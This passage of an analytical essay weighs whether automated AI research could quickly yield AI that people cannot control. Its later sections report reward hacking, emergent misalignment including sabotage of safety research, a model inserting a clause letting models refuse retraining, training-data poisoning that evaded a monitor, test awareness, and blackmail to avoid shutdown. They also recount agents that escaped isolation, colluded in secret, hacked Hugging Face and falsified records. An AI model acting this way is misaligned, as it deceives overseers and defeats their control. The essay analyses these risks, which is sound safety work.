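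By the last runs, a model would be obsolete long before the company finished training it. Companies have two main ways around this. First, they can keep improving a model they have already trained. Kaplan describes training as having two stages: a model learns from huge amounts of text, and then reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as writing code. A company can repeat or extend the second stage without repeating the first. Second, companies can make runs shorter. A sixfold gain in efficiency cuts a 90-day run to 15 days, but the new model is no better than the old one, so the company has to choose between a better model and a faster cycle. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

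### Ramez Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who was early to predict the fall in the cost of solar power, made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and that narrow forms of superintelligence exist, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research without people.

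In a feedback loop that just sustains itself, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research roughly enough to produce another 10% improvement. If the loop were five to ten times weaker, the first 10% would lead to only one or two percent more, and later rounds would add almost nothing. AI would have made research somewhat faster without setting off runaway progress.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), Naam notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their coding benchmark scores suggested they could do alone. He recalls that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He also saw no sign that AI progress as a whole had accelerated.

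Naam thinks this is because progress gets harder. Training and longer reasoning both give diminishing returns, so steady progress takes exponentially more resources. He points to Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If better AI is needed just to maintain that pace, little of its help is left to speed progress up.

If the relation between tokens and experiments held steadily, doubling the tokens would raise the number of experiments by only about 7%. But tokens, like running time, are a poor measure of what agents achieve, and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality. If OpenAI's researchers were already using all the compute they had, AI could not have raised the number much, however able it was. In that case the 7% figure is better evidence of a compute shortage than of weak AI.

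Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated has held up least well. Six weeks after his essay, METR published its estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its public index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, though that speedup began too early for automated AI research to have caused it. Naam could accept both findings and still deny that the loop sustains itself, but he can no longer cite a steady trend as evidence.

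Other parts of his case have held up better. In November OpenAI's agents still failed most of the longer tasks that its researchers delegated to them. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A company can make faster progress while paying more for each step, as Anthropic may be doing.

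Naam has since extended the argument to large groups of agents. He writes that many agents working in parallel solve a set of problems faster but help much less with harder problems, and that the gains may level off altogether. He sees this as a reason to doubt that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs. This is a strong objection to the assumption that each copy contributes as many ideas as a human researcher, but it is weaker against a feedback loop that also produces better models.

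Patel thinks researchers have overlooked many good ideas that are within reach. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, which reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because several of its ingredients were already known. If human researchers often miss such ideas, past progress makes new ones look scarcer than they are. But such ideas look easier in hindsight than they were, and the models in Epoch AI's October test mostly failed to find one that people had just found. Patel's argument supports a burst of progress better than it supports an explosion that continues after AI has used up the overlooked ideas.

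### Erdil's doubt about fixed resources

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, says in Patel's debate that he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a software-only explosion. In that scenario, AI would have to make enormous progress with a fixed amount of compute and, apart from what AI generates, a roughly fixed supply of data. The feedback would also have to continue through many orders of magnitude, until perhaps ten years of progress happened in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely.

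Erdil's doubt is about ten years of software progress, which at sixfold a year would make software about 60 million times as efficient. Past progress on anything like that scale came with huge growth in compute. The 370-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' calculation is far smaller. Someone could share Erdil's doubt about the larger gain and still worry about the smaller one, if fairly modest gains were enough to produce systems that people could not control. Whitfill and Wu say that a 2024 analysis by Erdil and others found that returns to research might be high enough for runaway growth, though on mixed and imperfect evidence.

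Data could run short even if compute did not. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and an explosion would presumably use it up sooner. Companies increasingly rely on data that models generate, especially in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. It is unclear how far this works in fields such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow and costly.

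Patel replies that AI researchers can improve data too. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the main improvements were in filtering text and creating synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so AI that could replace them could presumably do it too. This makes a fixed supply of human text less of an obstacle than Erdil's description implies, at least for the first stage. The need for compute remains, because researchers have to train models to find out which data is better.

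### Which objections would stop an explosion?

A shortage of compute would stop a software-only explosion if research needs near-full-size experiments and AI cannot learn to replace them with smaller ones. Automation would then speed up research once, and further acceleration would depend on how quickly companies could build chips and data centres. The explosion would also stop if Naam is right that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain it. In both cases AI could still become dangerous, but it would take years, and people could see it happening.

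Long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate would mostly delay the feedback. Long runs rule out the near-vertical growth at the end of the simple model, but progress could still reach several times today's pace. Hard-to-automate tasks would postpone the start of the explosion and limit its speed until AI learned to do them. They would stop it only if AI never learned to do some essential part of research.

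A partial shortage of compute could delay the feedback past the 18-month window, or it could not, depending on the assumptions. Suppose σ is 1, compute has 45% of the weight, and AI labour grows as fast as Davidson's more optimistic assumption allows. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, progress then takes more than three years after full automation to reach ten times today's pace. With half the weight on compute, it takes about 12 years. The starting point matters just as much. If automation had already tripled the pace before it became full, the time needed with 45% of the weight on compute would fall to about ten months. Even then, if full automation arrived in December 2027, progress would not reach ten times today's pace until October 2028, four months after the window closes.

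## Would AI that excels at AI research be able at everything else?

An AI could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be unable to overpower anyone. To take over in the way Christiano fears, AI systems would have to outplan their opponents, persuade people, break into computers, manage large organisations and get things done in the physical world.

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon after automated research mostly think other abilities will follow from the research. Mowshowitz argues that a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AI, and so will quickly have AI that can do any white-collar job. But the company would need a way to teach its AI about things that happen outside its data centres.

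### Walking and hammering

AI has improved fastest at programming, mathematics and computer security, and has changed the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople much less. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, explains the difference using the sim-to-real gap, a robotics term for the loss of performance when a robot trained in simulation has to act in the real world.

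The gap between simulation and reality is small for walking. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot by trial and error, completing years of simulated practice in a few hours, and a real robot could then walk without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, twists and slips in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train a robot to handle it, and people are even harder to simulate.

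Programming is like walking because code follows the same precise rules in training as anywhere else. Most office work is more like hammering because it depends on how other people react. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

AI companies can still teach such work, more slowly, by buying practice environments for one task at a time. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a finance expert assembles the documents and spreadsheets and defines success. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), the supplier Mechanize has an engineer spend about a week on each environment, to fix one failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, a hundred engineers could build a thousand environments in ten weeks. A rich company can easily afford that, but someone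 has to notice each failure first, and skill at one task may not carry over to the next.

### How badly do today's models learn?

A new employee learns much of the job by doing it, without a specially built environment for every task. Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack this ability and are much less productive as a result. His earlier essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares the sample efficiency of models and people, meaning how much they learn from a given amount of data.

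Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if we count the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience.

Larger models need less data, but size alone cannot close the gap. The Chinchilla rule for language models gives a model's prediction error as

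L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The published values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, an infinite N would remove the first fraction and let the second grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. The model could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside a gap of 50,000.

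The comparison leaves out what people see and feel. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf receive much less of this information but are just as intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of a model's training, because the human genome is far too small to store that much learning.

For common tasks, slow learning only makes training more expensive, and a company can train a model once at enormous cost and then use it billions of times. But nobody has millions of examples of overpowering a government to train a system on. A system trying to do that would have to learn from a few tries, against people who were also adapting.

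### Training inside a data centre

Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, according to Patel's introduction to their interview. Christiano expects such a system to be good at learning from real experience and at applying skills from simulated tasks to real ones, so it would not need to know everything about the outside world in advance.

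Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a detailed version of this argument. Automated researchers would first search for a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does, which they could do entirely inside the data centre. The company would then use the algorithm to train models to do real jobs, with far fewer examples than today's models need. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience.

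The argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a learning algorithm from Google DeepMind, mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah, yet they can use it to learn string theory. Forethought concludes that a good learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would very probably work on real-world tasks too. If so, the uneven skills of today's trained models are weak evidence about what their successors could learn.

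The first two examples, AlphaZero and the transformer, show that a learning method can work in a new field, but not that it will learn quickly there. AlphaZero learned each game by playing itself millions of times under rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. The transformer carried over to images and sound, but it needed huge amounts of data there too. People are the only example of fast learning across such a wide range, and that ability evolved through trial and error in the real world.

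Forethought replies that evolution did not select for human learning that carries over to string theory, whereas a company could select directly for AI learning that transfers to new tasks. It could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and a badly designed government computer system. If the method worked on such different tasks, it would probably work on other computer tasks. The company could also test it on a few real jobs. This is a good way to train AI for office work, but it provides much less practice against human opponents.

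Forethought is unsure that training a model from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, and says it is unclear how much progress language models have made on this. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model uses the information it is given without changing its weights. Models already learn far more efficiently this way than in training. Forethought expects that major improvements would require models to store their working notes as internal states instead of words, which would make the notes harder for people to read.

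In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research accelerates. That is possible, but it assumes that more research labour would solve data inefficiency. Researchers have known about this weakness for years, and most recent gains have come from more and better data.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, "and possibly only a couple of months".

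He still thinks that models learn badly. His earlier essay left open whether such models could do the research needed to fix this, but progress in mathematics has persuaded him that they can. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had absorbed so much knowledge did not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. By November 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of important results, and one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

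Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks these skills matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know which method works.

In his reply to critics, Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. Yet it is far better at practically every task than GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. If automated research achieved that much progress in one year, he expects the resulting systems to be generally capable, as people are. Progress would have to be roughly six times as fast, somewhat less than the tenfold speedup in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

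Patel's earlier essay gives the best reason to doubt this. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies spent heavily on human experts who wrote examples and marking schemes for one occupation after another. If that work produced much of the broad improvement, the same amount of progress made inside a data centre could improve a much narrower range of abilities. Patel's comparison of public training data does not settle this, because it covers only the first stage of training, and companies use most of the expert-made examples in later stages.

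Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

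The video-game test is probably the most useful of these, because it measures learning and can run entirely inside a data centre. Erdil, who doubts that an explosion is near, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store. Doing so would be strong evidence of better learning if the AI needed only a few hours of play per game, but much weaker evidence if it needed millions of attempts.

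### Is there anything in a data centre to practise on?

Reed thinks the data-centre plan will fail because AI will lack problems to practise on. AI gets good at what it practises, and for most tasks the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training AI on ordinary text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

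This makes sample efficiency seem less helpful than Forethought hopes. An algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing without examples. Simulated examples have a related weakness, because researchers who have never seen a task done well cannot tell whether the AI is getting better at it. Reed mentions a set of software repairs where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted. AI graders would probably be even worse at judging a simulated election campaign. The AI could then get better at getting high grades while learning little about elections.

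Reed also thinks that some of the necessary information does not exist yet. People reveal what they want by buying, voting and bargaining, so no simulator, however capable, can predict it. On this view, a system that had spent a year improving itself in isolation would produce elaborate plans that failed once people were involved.

Reed and Forethought disagree about whether a very fast learner would adapt to work outside AI research. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Forethought thinks that varied digital tasks and a few real ones would be enough. Nobody has run the decisive test, which would be to develop a learning method on one group of tasks and measure how fast it learned very different ones, including work with people. METR's November results fit Reed's view somewhat better, since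 models that could finish a week of checkable work did much worse when a task required judgment. But METR tested trained models, and Forethought's claim is about learning algorithms that nobody has built.

The strength of Reed's objection depends on the ability. It is weakest for hacking, because the target software can run inside the data centre and an attack either works or fails. That covers only the technical part of a break-in, though an important one. Persuasion is harder to practise. AI companies' models talk with customers constantly, but a conversation seldom reveals whether someone later did what the model suggested. Management may be easier to practise than Reed implies. A leading AI company is a large organisation with budgets, deadlines and competitors. AI that ran all its research would gain experience of allocating scarce resources among thousands of agents, but less of dealing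 with staff who distrust it.

The objection is strongest for war, politics and business, where opponents hide and change their plans. Even there, an AI company could get real data from armies, governments and firms that used its systems. Reed thinks this is the likely route to superintelligence. It would take longer, and other people could see much of it happening.

### Which gaps would protect people?

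AI abilities are very uneven. Reed points out that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law and consistently losing at noughts and crosses. But some weaknesses would hinder a takeover far more than others.

Even rare errors add up over a long plan. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nobody checks the work, a 20-step plan succeeds about 54% of the time and a 50-step plan about 22%. But an AI agent can often notice a mistake and try again, so long plans succeed more often than this.

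Some activities allow many more mistakes than others. An AI system trying to break into a network needs to succeed only once, and it can fail a thousand times first if nobody notices. A system hiding its intentions from its developers might give itself away with one mistake. Unreliability therefore protects people much better against long deceptions than against hacking.

The kind of mistake also matters, because poor vision would seriously handicap a robot but only slightly limit a system that works mainly through text and code.

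An AI's inability to edit a video is reassuring only if its cause would also limit the AI's ability to do something dangerous. If the AI hasn't been trained to use the editing software, a few weeks of practice might remove the weakness. If it can't learn a client's taste from a few rounds of comments, it would probably also struggle to learn how a particular opponent thinks. Patel's example seems to be of the second kind, since he has long complained about how poorly models learn. That makes it better evidence against an imminent takeover than an AI losing at noughts and crosses.

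Gaps in AI's abilities can also last a long time without making AI safe. invertedpassion expects even superintelligence to be uneven. The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he thinks their arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than its boldest forecasters expect, without changing the direction of its progress.

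### The abilities that matter, and the time they could take

To overpower people, AI systems would need to plan over long periods against opponents who adapt, and to coordinate many copies of themselves without constant supervision. They would also need to hack well enough to get or keep control of computers, and to persuade well enough to win some people's cooperation. Fast learning could make up for weaknesses in any of these. Without it, the systems would need to have learned nearly everything important before the conflict began.

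An AI system that can't do most human jobs, such as law or video editing, could still be a very dangerous opponent. It would not need robots at first, since it could pay or persuade people to do physical work. Robots would matter more if AI systems had to keep power stations and chip factories running without human help. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but running those facilities would require far more than that.

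AI could therefore become dangerous before it is "better than top experts at virtually all tasks". Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. The more dangerous abilities could come much sooner, especially hacking, which AI can practise inside a data centre. If the necessary planning and persuasion skills also improved along with AI research skills, this step would add almost no time.

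A system that still had to learn how real people and organisations behave would take longer. Forethought's four months of recordings depend on everyone cooperating, and many companies would refuse to hand over their data. AI suppliers currently win business clients by promising never to train on their data. Forethought thinks competition would eventually wear down this resistance, but that could easily take many months.

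Poor learning could also slow the explosion itself. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, it won't have that material to learn from, so it may be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought would be surprised if this and other data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, so one that would otherwise take 12 months could still take up to two years.

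If companies fully automate AI research in December 2027, only six months of the six-to-18-month window will remain. Four months of gathering data would leave two for everything else. The short timeline is therefore possible only if the dangerous abilities emerge during the explosion, with little practice in the outside world. If Reed is right that these abilities depend on using AI throughout the economy, developing them would probably add years.

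## Why might these systems not do what people want, and why would months be too short to fix it?

An AI system that could overpower people would be no threat if it never tried. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, asks separately whether superintelligent systems could permanently take power from humanity and whether they might be motivated to. Someone who finds the first idea far-fetched can still accept that, if the systems could take power, people would be relying on them not to.

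A system's motives develop during training, and developers do not write them in line by line. Training rewards what a model does but cannot directly reward its reasons for doing it.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

In reinforcement learning, a grader, such as a program or another model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores a failed attempt as a success, the attempt earns the same reward as a real success. Exploiting such grading errors is called reward hacking.

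Suppose someone mistakenly sets a coding task that has no solution. In five of 1,000 attempts, the model tricks the grader. Only those five earn a reward, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in them. A better grader would catch some of the tricks, but training would still reward any it missed. A company that fixed each cheat as it found it could end up with a model that cheats less often but more skilfully.

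OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

A model may learn a narrow lesson from such rewards, such as that a particular trick fools one grader, or a broad one, such as that anything is allowed if it passes. Both lessons can produce the same behaviour in training. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. When Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. Researchers call this spread from narrow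 to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

A system that pursues high scores by any means has a reason to deceive the people who check its work and to stop them from interfering, even if it doesn't hate people or seek power for its own sake.

### How a fault could reach the next model

Once AI does the research, a faulty model helps to make its successor. It can choose the wrong target when it designs the training, pass on its habits in the training data it writes, or reward answers that share its faults when it grades the output. Anthropic already uses Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and its risk report on the model considers the threat that an AI could alter the results of safety research.

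A fault can spread this way by accident. OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins (The Deep Feed, *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop*, 2026). A reward meant to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, and those answers then got into the training data for other models. Winsome Marketing reports that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and that GPT-5.5 launched with the habit before OpenAI had found its cause. The goblin mentions were harmless and easy to notice, but a slight preference for avoiding oversight could spread in the same way and be much harder to see.

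Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, gives a more worrying example, though it is only an anecdote. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he had not requested, which allowed a model to refuse changes it found abhorrent. After training, the model's consent to objectionable retraining was still zero, although the same method worked for other beliefs. Claude later admitted adding the clause and guessed that it had copied a common idea. That may well be true, but adding it on purpose would have had the same effect on the trained model.

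In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could do this deliberately. They asked Claude to produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned but get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

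*Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that some of the resulting models tried to expand their own capabilities and drafted exemptions from compliance rules. In a few tests, they tried to copy their own weights. Anthropic reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights anyone can download.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the game as deliberately one-sided. Claude did what they asked, could practise against the monitor, and faced only one of Anthropic's several defences, so the experiment isn't evidence that Claude would corrupt training data unprompted. But it does show that a company can't assume its training data is safe because a monitor approved it. An AI that ran the company's research might also have plenty of chances to practise.

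### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that in July 2026, while it was testing several models' hacking skills, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

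The cheating began when agents were given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They set up large joint projects to fool the scorer, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

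The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in anyway. They thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents falsified records, all in small and fairly obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is reassuring about their motives, but the false records could still have misled people who relied on them.

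The main model was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how released models treat ordinary users, but much better evidence about automated research, which would also involve many internal models working for long periods towards a score. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A company would want both traits in an AI researcher. OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

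OpenAI had warnings before its agents hacked Hugging Face. In May, it shut down a message board that agents in training had set up, according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to another improvised board, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

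Better security would help, but researchers told Axios that it would not be enough on its own as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said the underlying problem is "not something you can solve overnight".

### More work than people can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much work people would have to supervise. It assumes that a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the AI researchers would produce.

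The estimate assumes that the company has enough compute to run all 10,000 AI researchers and their experiments. If their number then grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's AI computing capacity, the ratio would reach about a million to one after four years. The starting figure is reasonable, since Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's computers could generate ten times as many tokens. With only 100 AI researchers, the initial ratio would still be 100 to one.

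People would not need to read everything, since most of the text would be routine working and random checks would find common faults. But random checks are a very poor way to find rare faults. If people read one page in 10,000, they would see a fault that affects 100,000 pages a day about ten times a day, but a fault that affects one page a day only about once in 27 years.

A company would therefore need AI monitors to choose what people see. Many of today's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Wijk and colleagues also used chains of thought to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Lermen warns that models do not always write down their real reasoning. An automated researcher told to improve efficiency might also switch to a design that reasons in internal states instead of words. People tend to stop checking an automated process after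 its first few results are right.

The Hugging Face investigation ran into the volume problem on a small scale. Its three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their automated search for falsified records missed some cases.

### How long does it take to find a fault?

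About six weeks passed between the first warnings in late May and the attack in July. If progress were ten times as fast, six weeks would bring more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace. A company could replace the model behind the warnings with a far more capable one before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

Finding the cause of a behaviour takes longer than noticing it. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. To find out, according to METR in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. They might also have to remove parts of the data and retrain the models to see what changes. AI could speed up the searching much more than the retraining.

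Lermen expects faster research to speed up alignment less than other AI work, partly because alignment is harder to measure. A computer can check whether code works, and on one well-known programming benchmark the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. No comparable score exists for whether a model is honest when nobody is watching or would accept correction. Some open questions are also conceptual, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

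Human judgment may also become less useful. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Conitzer compares asking people for feedback on a superintelligent system's decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. A dog has preferences about simple things such as food, but it cannot understand that choice. The comparison is too pessimistic for the first few months of an intelligence explosion, when expert reviewers could still follow much of the work, but it fits the later stages better.

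### Tests that models recognise

Testing each new model before letting it build the next might not reveal a problem, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Lermen reports that Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while measurements of its internal activity suggested that it was aware of the test in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal of that awareness, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, so the model's good results were partly, though apparently not mainly, due to its recognising the test.

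Some evidence points the other way. One study that Lermen cites found that reasoning models were more likely to produce unsafe answers when they thought they were being tested. Another, a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, concluded that the leading models were not yet worryingly good at stealth. Measurements of Mythos Preview show that developers can sometimes detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model does not mention it.

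In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes later work at Anthropic, suggests that training a model on the test itself can hide misalignment without removing it, and that teaching principles carries over better to new situations. Developers can therefore do better than fixing one test failure at a time, but they need new tests to find out whether they have succeeded. In an intelligence explosion, they would need new tests every few weeks.

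### Can AI do the alignment research?

AI labour that speeds up capabilities could also work on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and refined them for up to 48 hours. To discourage cheating, a monitor read their code and a separate program scored the results. The final check used a benchmark that the agents never saw.

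For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

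The more important limitation is that every fault already had several good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear scores partly because these are comparatively safe to automate. Without a clear score, an automated researcher's mistakes could get past the people judging its work. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not carry over to the hidden test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would go through in an intelligence explosion.

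These results are still good evidence that automation would speed up more than capabilities. Once people can measure a fault, AI may be able to reduce it within days. People would then spend more of their time developing the measurements. That work is slow, and METR's tests suggest AI is still bad at it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a broader plan in which developers would control the motives and options of each generation of AI well enough to use its labour safely, then use that labour to make the next generation safe. He argues that systems with very alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The first generation would need enough honesty and diligence to do good safety research under supervision, but not perfect values.

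The plan depends on catching bad research. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes a test of this on 11 AI safety projects with sabotaged code. Given one sabotaged and one honest version, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI assistance did slightly worse. Both results are far from reliable, though a company could also combine several auditors, repeat important experiments and watch the AI researchers as they work. These precautions take time, and a company in a race would be tempted to skip them.

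### Does good behaviour now predict good behaviour later?

Current models do what people ask most of the time. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The company found four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The search covered only one kind of incident, but the result makes it hard to believe that Claude is constantly trying to escape.

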